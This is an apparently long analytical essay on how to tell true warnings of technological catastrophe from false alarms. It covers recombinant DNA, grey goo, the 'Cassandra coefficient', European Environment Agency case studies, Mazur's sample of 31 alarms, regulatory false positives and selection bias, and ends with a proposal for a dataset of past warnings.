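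Several findings then reduced the fear. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium could not easily become one that causes epidemics. The same year, researchers discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot process. In 1979, a government team reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and decades of routine experiments of this kind have since caused no known outbreak.

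The alarm about these experiments was therefore false, and because the NIH acted on it, it was also a regulatory false positive. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the affair as a mistake. The precaution was still sensible. The scientists had said that they did not know the risk, without predicting disaster. Their pause lasted seven months, and they could loosen the rules as results came in. The precaution delayed some laboratories by years, especially those working on tumour viruses, but a new cancer spreading through gut bacteria would have been very hard to reverse.

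The rules themselves might have prevented an outbreak, as with other warnings that people acted on. That explanation became less likely with each year that researchers worked under looser rules without an outbreak. The evidence also did not show that every use of the technique was safe. In 2001 Australian researchers added a single gene to mousepox and unexpectedly made it lethal to vaccinated mice.

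### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler, the best-known early advocate of nanotechnology, described microscopic machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined one that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would have produced about 69 billion machines. In under two days they would outweigh the Earth. If they could live on ordinary plants and animals, they might turn the living world into what people called grey goo. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in 2000.

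The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the machines never run short of resources. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would have several thousand tonnes of descendants within a day, but in practice the food runs out first. Drexler replied that machines might be tougher than anything that had evolved.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that such machines could not work because their "fingers" would be too big and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that his design did not need such fingers and that living cells already assemble molecules. They ended their exchange in 2003 without agreeing. The next year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody would need a free-roaming replicator, because fixed machines in a factory could do the same work more efficiently. That made an accident improbable, but someone could still build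 a replicator on purpose.

No experiment has settled the matter, because nobody has come close to building such a machine. In the mid-2000s one advocacy group expected the technology within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control it. That forecast failed, but the undated claim that such machines are possible and would be dangerous remains unresolved.

### How soon a test was possible

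All four alarms were about a process that might sustain itself: a neutron chain reaction, the burning of nitrogen, the spread of infectious bacteria or the self-copying of machines. The danger in each case depended on whether a number like *k* could exceed 1.

| Alarm | Raised | What could settle it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1933 | Counting neutrons, then building a reactor | Over 5 years for the count, 9 for the reactor |
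| Burning atmosphere | 1942 | Comparing the heat gained with the heat lost | Weeks for a first answer |
| Recombinant DNA | Early 1970s | Experiments with mice and weakened bacteria | 5 to 8 years |
| Grey goo | 1986 | Measurements on a working replicator | 40 years so far |

The quality of the theory does not distinguish Szilard's warning from the false alarms. Szilard's theory in 1934 was worse than Teller's theory that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so anyone judging by the calculations would have worried more about Teller's warning. Szilard had the wrong elements and relied on a particle that does not exist.

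Szilard had claimed only that some element would sustain a chain reaction, so his failures with beryllium and indium were weak evidence against him. But there were just 92 elements to try, so testing them all could have confirmed or refuted his claim. No such search could refute Drexler's claim, because engineers can always propose another design. Forty years without a replicator are therefore much stronger evidence against early dates for one than against the idea itself.

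Unlike Teller, the biologists and the physicists of 1939 could also run a small experiment without risking the disaster they feared. A few fast neutrons in a New York laboratory harmed nobody, and within weeks they turned what Fermi called a remote possibility into a research programme.

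## Case studies of experts who were ignored

After a disaster, it often emerges that an expert had foreseen it and nobody acted. Several writers have collected such cases to learn what the warnings had in common. The best-known collection is by Richard Clarke, who ran US counter-terrorism policy from the White House before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, who also served on the National Security Council.

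### Working back from the disaster

*Warnings* (2017), by Clarke and Eddy, describes seven cases in which people ignored an expert's correct warning: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of Islamic State, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the financial crisis of 2008. It calls these experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true visions nobody believed. Clarke told the website Big Think that the idea came from official investigations, which almost always turned up someone who had predicted the disaster.

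Clarke and Eddy started from disasters and looked for people who had foreseen them, so every warning in the first half of the book was correct. Looking back from a disaster also makes it easy to remember a warning as clearer than it was. In the same interview, Clarke said that someone had testified, before the Fukushima reactors were built, that a tsunami would one day make them melt down. The seismologist Yukinobu Okamura did warn a safety panel that an enormous tsunami from the year 869 could recur, but he did so in 2009, when the plant had been running for 38 years.

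### The Cassandra coefficient

From the seven cases Clarke and Eddy drew 24 traits, which they sorted into four parts and called the Cassandra coefficient.

| Part | Traits |
|---|---|
| The warning | Something could be done about the danger; it has never happened before; most experts wrongly dismiss it; it is too big to grasp; it sounds like fiction; it is obvious, yet people overlook it |
| The audience | Nobody is clearly responsible; leaders have other plans; they can't follow the evidence; they dislike the remedy on principle; they lack courage; they settle for token measures; they fail to notice the unusual |
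| The warner | Is a proven expert; relies on data; puts people off; thinks differently from colleagues; questions accepted views; feels personally responsible; is anxious |
| The critics | Want more proof than anyone can get in time; have money or reputation at stake; are not experts; say that now is not the time |

A reader rates each trait as high, medium, low or absent, according to an IBM blog post. There is no formula for combining the ratings. Larry Garber, who reviewed the book in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), says Clarke and Eddy prefer an analyst's judgment.

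### First occurrence syndrome

People tend to discount whatever has never happened before, which Clarke and Eddy call "first occurrence syndrome". Clarke illustrated it on The Jordan Harbinger Show with Charles Allen, the US intelligence officer responsible for warnings. In July 1990 Allen saw Iraqi troops making stealthy preparations that would be pointless in an exercise or a bluff, and he warned that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait. CIA analysts objected that no Arab country had ever invaded another and that Arabs would not fight in the July heat. Iraq invaded on 2 August. The analysts were also wrong about the history, since Syrian tanks had entered Jordan in 1970.

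A low starting probability is reasonable for something unprecedented, because most things that have never happened will not happen next month either. But leaving that probability unchanged when evidence arrives is a mistake. Suppose an analyst gave an invasion a 1 in 50 chance, or odds of 1 to 49, and such troop movements were 100 times as likely before a real invasion as at other times. The CIA's doubts would have been sound without the troop movements, but with them the odds should have risen to about 2 to 1 in favour of an invasion.

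### Madoff through the scheme

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Madoff reported gains whether share prices rose or fell. His supposed strategy also required more options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell shares at a set price) than existed in the market, as Eddy explained in *Why Warnings Matter*, an episode of The James Altucher Show. The fraud collapsed in December 2008.

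Markopolos has most of the traits of the warner. He was an expert with data, he persisted for years, and SEC staff found him obnoxious. The SEC fits the pattern for the audience less well. Clarke says its lawyers could not follow the mathematics, but investigating fraud was plainly their job, so responsibility was not spread too widely. Clarke also treats the warning as one about a first occurrence, although Ponzi schemes are named after a fraud of 1920.

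Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, rated the same case in *Book review*, on his blog Bayesian Investor. He scored the warner high, the audience moderate, and the warning and the critics low, and concluded that under the scheme he would have given Markopolos's warnings somewhat low priority. He also doubted that complexity was the obstacle, since many finance experts distrusted Madoff and the SEC could have caught him by simpler means. Clarke and Eddy built the scheme partly from this case. If informed people can score even this case so differently, ratings of a warning whose outcome is still unknown will depend heavily on the rater.

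### Traits that true and false warnings share

McCluskey's main complaint is that Clarke and Eddy chose their warnings well but failed to explain how. He notes that thousands of competent people try to attract attention by warning that some company is in trouble, and he sees too little difference between those who turn out to be right and those who don't. When he started applying their scheme to other warnings, including a well-known joke about the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", or water, he got the answer "maybe" each time.

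Part of the difficulty is that Clarke and Eddy want the coefficient to identify warnings that are both probably accurate and likely to be ignored, but most of the traits outside the warner's column help predict only whether a warning will be ignored. A president with other plans will neglect a false warning as readily as a true one. Some traits may even be evidence against a warning's accuracy, because a danger that is unprecedented, enormous and like something from a film, such as an alien invasion, is usually less probable than an ordinary one.

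The warner's traits are more relevant, but people who were wrong had them too. Edwin Kilbourne, who supported the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, was a leading influenza expert, and the blood tests from Fort Dix were real data. Clarke and Eddy praise the analyst Meredith Whitney for foreseeing the near-collapse of Citigroup. In December 2010 she said on television, with as much expertise and confidence as before, that American cities and other local governments might soon default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, but no defaults on that scale followed.

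An abrasive or obsessive manner is even weaker evidence that a warning is correct. Clarke told Big Think that Cassandras become more strident when people ignore or ridicule them, and that this puts their listeners off. Being ignored for years would have the same effect on someone who was mistaken. Clarke also said that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before. This sign is more useful because anyone can check it before the outcome is known, and it would have counted against Whitney in 2010.

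To explain how to tell a Cassandra from a Chicken Little, Eddy listed the warner's traits again. Clarke has a better answer. He says that true Cassandras show their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, and the experts can't do it. Harbinger suggested that people could use first occurrence syndrome to defend any baseless fear, such as a fear of terrorists from countries that had never sent any. Clarke replied that he would ask to see the data and the risk analysis.

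That is the right request, but it makes the other traits largely unnecessary. Clarke also keeps a claim open because he has failed to disprove it. He told Harbinger that he had never been able to disprove that an al-Qaeda bomb-maker had helped the Oklahoma City bombers of 1995, so the question was still open. Claims about secret meetings can rarely be disproved. People can also draw bad inferences from sound data. Clarke thinks it telling that critics of James Hansen's sea level forecast never say that his data are wrong, but they do say that he makes leaps from the data to the forecast, which is a serious objection if true.

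### The warnings of 2017

In the second half of the book, Clarke and Eddy apply the scheme to seven experts whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, and leave readers to judge the warnings. Yudkowsky, their expert on AI, feared an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, uses its greater ability to improve it again, and soon far surpasses people.

McCluskey thought the chapter described Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but made two mistakes. It said nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did. It also said Yudkowsky hoped to control advanced AI through checks and balances, which McCluskey compared to mice trying to control humans the same way. Several traits clearly fit the AI warning: nothing like it has happened, nobody is clearly responsible, and Clarke says people think of the film *The Terminator*.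 None of these is evidence about whether an AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving itself.

| Danger | Expert | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic disease | Laurie Garrett, journalist | COVID-19 spread around the world in 2020 |
| Artificial intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI is far more capable and helps with AI research, but has caused no catastrophe |
| Sea level rise | James Hansen, climate scientist | The sea has risen by about 4 centimetres since 2017 |
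| Gene editing | Jennifer Doudna, biochemist | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018; no widespread harm |
| Machinery connected to the internet | Joe Weiss, control-system engineer | Repeated attacks on industrial companies; no mass casualties |
| Asteroid impact | David Morrison, astronomer | No city hit; NASA shifted a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 |
| Nuclear winter | Alan Robock, climate scientist | No nuclear war, so no test |

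Only the pandemic warning has clearly come true, and it was general, which made it easy to get right. Nine years without a large asteroid impact is almost no evidence either way, because such impacts are so rare. The warning about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, applies only if there is a nuclear war.

Sea level is the only case with figures to check. Clarke said in 2017 that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. It is now rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year, roughly twice the rate of the early 1990s. Even if that rate began to double every ten years, the sea would rise only about 2 metres by 2075, so Clarke's dates look wrong. Hansen's own paper was more careful, projecting a rise of several metres in about 50, 100 or 200 years, depending on whether ice loss doubled every 10,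 20 or 40 years. Its slower projections could still prove right.

This is a weak test of the scheme. Clarke and Eddy did not publish a matching list of low-scoring warnings, so nobody can check whether the high-scoring ones came true more often.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013, focus less on the personalities of those who gave warnings. The first has 14 case studies, including asbestos, CFCs, X-rays and mad cow disease. Its editors asked each contributor the same four questions: when the first credible warning came, what governments and others did about it, what losses resulted from their action or inaction, and what people could learn from the case.

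Certain causes of delay recur. Regulators took a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, often when nobody had looked for harm. Specialists missed problems outside their field. Engineers judged the petrol additive MTBE by its effect on engines and air, and it then contaminated drinking water. Some regulators also had a stake in the product. Britain's agriculture ministry was supposed to both support the beef industry and protect people who ate beef, and the government kept insisting that beef was safe until March 1996, when it conceded that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans.

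These explanations are plausible, and the common questions make the cases easier to compare than Clarke and Eddy's. But the editors looked for hazards that were already well established, and in nearly all of them action came late. A regulator who waits for more evidence looks negligent in such a collection, though sensible regulators also wait when a warning is false. Dating the delay from the first warning creates a similar problem, because that warning may have been easy to overlook at the time, as Lucy Deane's 1898 remark about asbestos was.

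The second volume includes a chapter on false positives, and it also covers some hazards that were still in dispute. Another chapter argues that mobile phones increase the risk of brain tumours, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization, led by Ken Karipidis, concluded that they probably do not.

### Intelligence warnings that worked

Researchers who study intelligence services have begun to compare failures with successes. In a 2017 review titled *Constructing Cassandra*, the CIA historian Randy Burkett contrasts two books from 2013, one of which has the same title. In that book, Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn blame the CIA's failures on its culture but leave out its successes. Burkett objects that they therefore cannot explain why the same culture did not prevent those successes. He adds that none of their four cases clearly includes someone who predicted exactly what happened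 and could have changed the outcome.

The other book, by Erik Dahl, also examines successes and lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. Dahl distinguishes strategic warning that an enemy intends to attack from tactical warning of when, where and how the attack will come. He found that leaders usually had plenty of strategic warning even before the failures, but they lacked tactical warning specific enough to act on. In the successes, leaders had specific tactical warning and were willing to listen.

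By Clarke's account, the warnings before 11 September 2001 fit this pattern. He asked for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda in January and got one on 4 September, but he and his colleagues could not say when, where or how it would attack. Clarke blames the new administration's fixed agenda and CIA officials who withheld the news that some of the hijackers were already in the country. If Dahl is right, the missing details mattered more than the agenda. A more specific warning succeeded in 2022, when a company's intelligence team predicted the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine to within a day. The team's former head writes in The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* that executives believed the warning and moved staff in time.

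Proctor (2025) reviews *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a collection of 16 successes and failures. Its editors separate cases in which an intelligence service failed to detect or report a threat from those in which leaders failed to act on a report. Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras all belong to the second group. Proctor finds that the cases generally support Dahl, but strategic warning was useful in one of them. After general warnings that hostile states might acquire sensitive technology by buying companies, the Norwegian government put a law in place. When a firm with Russian connections tried to buy the engine maker Bergen Engines, the government could use that law to stop the sale.

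Most warnings of AI catastrophe are strategic in Dahl's sense, because they do not specify when or how it would happen. Leaders may hesitate over them because they lack details, not because they are biased. The Norwegian case suggests that such a warning can still justify preparing the legal powers and monitoring that a government would need if a specific warning arrived.

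## Samples of true and false alarms, and selection bias

All seven of Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras were right, and so were nearly all the early warnings in the European Environment Agency's first volume. Such collections cannot show how often warnings come true, because they leave out the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Lists of groundless panics, such as those about coffee and trains, have the opposite bias.

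### How memory changes the proportions

Suppose that people give 1,000 warnings over a century and that 100 of them are true, a base rate of 10 percent. True warnings lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, so suppose people later remember 80 percent of the true warnings but only 5 percent of the false ones. They then remember 80 true warnings and 45 false ones, so 64 percent of the warnings they remember were right. Someone who collects old newspaper stories about panics might have the opposite bias and remember almost only false warnings.

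| | All warnings | Remembered by someone who notices disasters | Remembered by someone who notices panics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| False | 900 | 45 | 720 |
| Share true | 10% | 64% | 0.7% |

Both people could describe every case accurately and still have distorted lists, because their chance of remembering a warning depends on whether it was true. The person who notices disasters has an 80 percent chance of remembering a true warning and a 5 percent chance of remembering a false one, so a true warning is 16 times as likely to be on the list. The real odds that a warning is true are 1 to 9, but the odds on this person's list are 16 to 9.

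Anyone who knew the ratio could correct the distortion, but finding the ratio requires knowing how many false warnings everybody has forgotten. A longer list would not reduce the distortion. If the same person lived through ten times as many warnings and remembered them in the same way, about 64 percent of the remembered ones would still be true.

A list of successes is also a poor guide to what true warnings look like. Suppose that 60 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones come from people who have published their data. Of the 1,000 warnings, 60 true ones and 180 false ones would then come from such people. A warning with published data would have a 25 percent chance of being true (60 in 240), compared with 10 percent for warnings in general.

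Someone who studied only true warnings could find that 60 percent of them came with published data, but not that 20 percent of false warnings did. If the figure for false warnings were also 60 percent, the probability that a warning with published data is true would stay at 10 percent. If it were 90 percent, the probability would fall below 7 percent. A sample of true warnings alone therefore can't show whether published data makes a warning more likely to be true, less likely or neither.

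Some traits appear in a collection of cases only because the compilers selected for them. Clarke and Eddy looked for experts whom people had ignored, so the fact that all their experts were ignored cannot help anyone recognise the next true warning.

### Hindsight, prevention and extinction

Hindsight makes true warnings look more numerous and more convincing than they were. After a disaster, people search for earlier remarks and events that now seem to point towards it. Within a day of the Virginia Tech shootings in April 2007, CBS News published an online article headed "Warning Signs from Student Gunman". Nobody searched as hard through the lives of students who showed similar signs and never hurt anyone. People can count a vague remark as a warning if a disaster follows, but they forget it if nothing happens.

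Scholars can make this error too. In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, a study of warnings about foreign conflicts, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue that earlier research on preventing conflict tended to count too many warnings and exaggerate how persuasive they were.

Prevented harms have the opposite effect, because a true warning that people act on can look like a false alarm, as the ozone warning now does to some people. Suppose governments act on 30 of the 100 true warnings and prevent the harm. A historian who counts those 30 as false alarms will report a base rate of 7 percent instead of 10.

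The same mistake makes good evidence look less useful. Governments are more likely to act on well-supported warnings, so suppose all 30 misclassified warnings came with published data. Of the 70 warnings the historian still counts as true, 30 came with published data, or 43 percent. Of the 930 the historian counts as false, 210 did, or 23 percent. The likelihood ratio appears to be 1.9, when the real figure is 3.

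Extinction would also hide true warnings, because nobody would be left to record that they were right. Suppose 100 civilisations each receive one warning of their own extinction, and ten of the warnings are true but go unheeded. Historians in the ninety surviving civilisations would each correctly report that the warning they received was false, even though a tenth of all the warnings were true. Survivors would report this whatever share of the warnings were true.

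People who warn of extinction can make too much of this selection bias. A danger that could kill everyone would usually be more likely to kill a tenth or half of them, and survivors can count those disasters. If a kind of danger has had many chances to kill everyone and has never come close, that is some evidence against it. The bias also weakens only one argument against warnings of extinction, that they have always been wrong, and it is not evidence that any particular warning is true.

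Nobody knows the net effect of these errors. Memory can raise or lower the apparent share of true warnings, hindsight raises it, and prevention and extinction lower it. The only real remedy is to choose cases by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out.

### Mazur's 31 alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to this than anyone else who has studied public warnings. He started from cases that Edward Lawless had gathered for *Technology and Social Shock* (1977). Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology worried part of the public. They studied 45 of these in detail, aiming for a representative set but not closely following any specific criteria. They excluded ordinary transport accidents and fires, dangers at work, and nearly everything to do with government security.

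Mazur checked 31 of the alarms, dating from 1948 to 1971, against later research and judged 18 to be true and 13 false. His cases included asbestos, DDT, thalidomide, mercury pollution, oral contraceptives and the flavouring MSG, according to RFF's announcement of a seminar he gave, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

He then looked for differences that a newspaper reader could have noticed at the time. The clearest difference was in who gave the warning. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at an established institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own, rather than when the news was already full of other health scares. A likely reason is that one scare makes editors and readers eager for the next, so weaker claims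 get published.

The amount and tone of the coverage were unrelated to whether a warning was valid. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book by the journalist J. W. Anderson, quotes Mazur's finding that heavily promoted warnings "were no more or less likely to be valid" than others. People who dismiss a danger because journalists are making a fuss about it, or believe in it for the same reason, are therefore relying on a sign that did not work in Mazur's sample.

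Anderson also points out an exception. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962) had neither of Mazur's good signs, yet DDT was harming eagles and other birds. Carson had some scientific training but was not a research scientist at an institution, and her book appeared soon after two other alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

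Mazur's method has a great advantage over a list of Cassandras. Lawless had finished choosing cases by 1977, so his choices could not depend on what scientists discovered later, and the sample includes both true and false warnings. But every case had already become a public controversy, so a warning that appeared in one journal and got no further attention could not be included. The figure of 18 in 31, or 58 percent, applies to alarms that made the news and that Lawless's team thought worth studying.

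The sample is also small. Even if the 31 cases were a random draw from all such controversies, the share of true warnings in the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. Changing the verdict on two or three cases could noticeably weaken or strengthen any of the patterns.

A finding that one kind of source was right twice as often as others will not hold everywhere, because it depends on the base rate, the share of all warnings that are true. Suppose that scientists at institutions gave 16 of the 31 warnings and were right 13 times, while other people gave 15 and were right 5 times. These numbers are invented, but they fit Mazur's totals and his comparison. The scientists then gave 13 of the 18 true warnings and 3 of the 13 false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. In Mazur's sample, learning that a warning came from one of these scientists would raise the probability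 that it is true from 58 to 81 percent. If only 10 percent of warnings were true, the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability to about 26 percent.

### Eighty-eight accusations of overreaction

Sceptics of regulation have published many lists of health scares that they consider groundless. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its first volume of late lessons, its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged examples of unnecessary precautions. Hansen and Tickner gave a longer account in the agency's second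 volume.

They define a regulatory false positive as a case in which regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, but later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Ordering more research does not count as a measure. They took the phrase "high confidence" from a scale used in climate assessments, where it means 67 to 95 percent.

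In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner list their verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence supports the danger | Acid rain; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones; the sweetener cyclamate |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
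| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at only one of several dangers | Hair dye; nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was not real | Saccharin; food irradiation |

The 28 real risks include ozone depletion and global warming, which American books of the 1990s had presented as false alarms. This is a reason to check a sceptic's list of false alarms before drawing conclusions from it.

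The nitrites case shows why Hansen and Tickner separated trade-offs from false positives. Nitrites prevent botulism in bacon and sausages, but they can form substances that cause cancer. In the late 1970s, American officials decided against a ban and instead made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the suspect substances. The danger of a ban was not evidence that nitrites were harmless, although critics had cited it when they called the scare groundless.

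Besides the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, Hansen and Tickner accepted three cases as genuine false positives. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and the United States required warning labels on it from 1977. Most scientists later concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats is not relevant to people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found that food treated with ordinary doses of radiation was safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture arranged for farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the crop as it had the year before. The fungus returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

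All four false alarms involved extrapolation, although Hansen and Tickner see few parallels between them. The alarms about saccharin and irradiated bacon extrapolated from one species to another, using animal experiments that proved a poor guide to people. Swine flu and the maize fungus were real diseases, but officials extrapolated from one season to the next and wrongly expected them to spread widely. None of the four alarms began with a count of large numbers of people already harmed, as the warning about smoking did. Four cases are far too few to establish a rule, especially since many true warnings also involved extrapolation.

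The chapter also defends the officials. Nobody in 1977 could have known that the finding about saccharin applied only to rats, and withdrawing approval for the bacon was reasonable given the animal results. A sensible decision can still count as a false positive. People who cite the four cases as examples of official foolishness need evidence about what officials knew at the time.

### Cox's criticism

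The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a critique, *Regulatory False Positives*, the same year (Cox 2007). He called testing the precautionary principle on real cases an excellent idea, but argued that the three researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm.

According to Cox, they had called a risk real because a company had contaminated its own product, or because scientists knew of no safe threshold for a substance, although not knowing a threshold is different from knowing that small doses do harm. They had taken regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and had used assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that dioxin in the soil was dangerous. They had also treated reported statistical associations as established causes. Cox argued that criteria like these could lead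 them to classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

At least one entry on the list supports him. In 1998 officials in Sydney told residents to boil their drinking water after a laboratory reported large numbers of the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. The water system served about three million people, but health officials found no consistent rise in illness. Researchers have disagreed about whether the parasite was there or the laboratory had made mistakes. Hansen and Tickner list the case as a real risk, though the category "the jury is still out" would fit better.

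Hansen and his two colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, either because they disagree about when evidence is good enough to close a case or because they count an official statement as regulation. They say they have made their method transparent so that others can repeat it, and that the large number of cases gives them confidence in the main result.

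Publishing the list is a good answer to the objection that the classifications are subjective, since anyone can reclassify the cases. The number of cases is a weaker answer, because if a rule classifies too many risks as real, applying it to 88 cases instead of 20 doesn't reduce the error.

Cox's criticism would move some cases from "real risk" to "the jury is still out", but it would not show that they were false alarms. If half of the 28 real risks moved, the undecided group would grow from 32 to 46 and become a majority, while the number of confirmed false positives would still be four. The review would then mainly show that such disputes are hard to settle, and it would give less support to the claim that critics of regulation are usually wrong.

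### Why 4 in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

The review examined 88 accusations of overreaction and found that four, or 4.5 percent, met its standard. That is not the share of all alarms that are false. If lawyers examined 88 prisoners who say they are innocent and found conclusive proof for four, the result would not show how often courts convict the innocent. The lawyers would not have counted the other prisoners, some of whom may be innocent too, and would not have shown that the remaining 84 are guilty.

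Four confirmed false alarms could be found whether false alarms were common or rare. Regulators might have acted on 1,000 warnings, 300 of them false, with critics noticing only some of the false ones and later science settling only four of those. Or they might have acted on 1,000 warnings of which only five were false, and critics found four of them. Calculating the rate of false alarms requires a count of all the warnings, or at least of all those that led to regulation.

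The definition leaves out many false alarms in the ordinary sense. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that false alarm isn't among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The unregulated group is defined by what regulators did, regardless of whether the warning was right, so it also includes correct warnings. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker stopped selling it in 1974, after it had caused serious infections.

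Showing that something is harmless is also much harder than showing that it is harmful. A single good study can reveal a large danger, but ruling out every small or delayed one may take decades. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Under such a strict standard, false alarms tend to remain in the undecided group. If all 32 undecided risks proved unreal, and regulators had acted on every one, false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the list.

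Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with cases in which regulators acted too late. But most of their evidence about late action comes from the agency's case studies of neglected hazards. Those case studies and the list of four confirmed false positives were assembled in different ways, so comparing them cannot show which error is more common.

They explain the low number partly by saying that regulators try to avoid false positives, that courts review regulators' decisions, and that making a rule is slow. These reasons also limit what the low number can prove about warnings in general. Suppose regulators act only on warnings that are at least 90 percent likely to be true. At most about a tenth of their rules will then be mistaken, even if nine-tenths of all warnings are false. Mistaken rules would be rare mostly because regulators are cautious, and would become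 more common if regulators began acting on weaker evidence.

Cancer researchers have had a similar dispute. Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, objected that others had used a few selected examples to claim that false positives are common. Demetriou, Straif and Vineis (2012), in *From testing to estimation*, started more systematically. They searched for possible false positives in IARC's Group 3, the agents it has evaluated but cannot classify as causing cancer or not. Critics of epidemiology had not chosen these agents to prove a point, but an agent in Group 3 may still turn out to be harmful, so this method can identify only potential false positives.

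### A dataset of technology warnings

Some people concerned about AI have called for a dataset of past warnings that new technologies would be disastrous, to answer sceptics who say such warnings are nearly always wrong. One proposal was to record whether several people who worked on the technology thought it dangerous, and whether the warning could have withstood scrutiny at the time. The proposed budget was up to $20,000, and the work was to take about two months.

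No such dataset seems to exist yet. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a wiki page with examples of warning signs from nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs, genetically modified organisms and medical research. The page could supply cases, but they were chosen as examples of events that might prompt people to act, so the proportion of true to false alarms among them means little. Mazur's 31 alarms are still the closest to a fair sample, and they end in 1971.

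A useful dataset would have to begin with documents from before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could draw days at random from a century of newspapers, scientific journals and parliamentary hearings, and record every warning they found about a technology. Without the journals, they would miss warnings that never became famous. Starting with Lawless's original list of more than 200 episodes would take less work, but it covers only the news that worried the public.

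Each entry should record one claim, including the harm it predicted, the size of that harm and when it was expected. "The year 2000 bug" would need at least two entries, one for predictions of errors in bills and records and another for predictions that essential services would collapse. Researchers would also have to identify repeated warnings. If 500 newspapers printed the same scientist's warning, counting it as 500 independent warnings would let a single success or failure dominate the result.

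The people who describe the evidence for a warning should not know whether it came true, because knowing that it did will make it easier for them to believe that it would have survived scrutiny at the time. One team could read only documents dated before the outcome and record who gave the warning, what they had measured and how critics replied. Another team would decide separately whether the harm occurred. Obscure cases would be especially useful, because this would not work for tobacco or thalidomide, where everybody knows what happened.

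The dataset should classify outcomes as true, false, prevented or unresolved, and require independent evidence that people prevented the harm. Researchers could then publish a range instead of a single rate. If a sample of 300 warnings contained 40 true, 160 false and 100 unresolved, the share of true warnings would be between 13 and 47 percent. Dropping the unresolved cases would give 20 percent and hide most of the uncertainty.

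To include about 30 true warnings, researchers would need a random sample of 300 warnings if one in ten is true, and 3,000 if one in a hundred is. They could save work with a case-control design like Doll and Hill's, gathering as many true warnings as they could find and comparing them with a random sample of false ones. This could show, for example, that a trait appears in 60 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones. But, like any case-control study, it would not show what fraction of all warnings are true. The researchers would also have to include forgotten true warnings, or they would be comparing famous warnings with ordinary ones.

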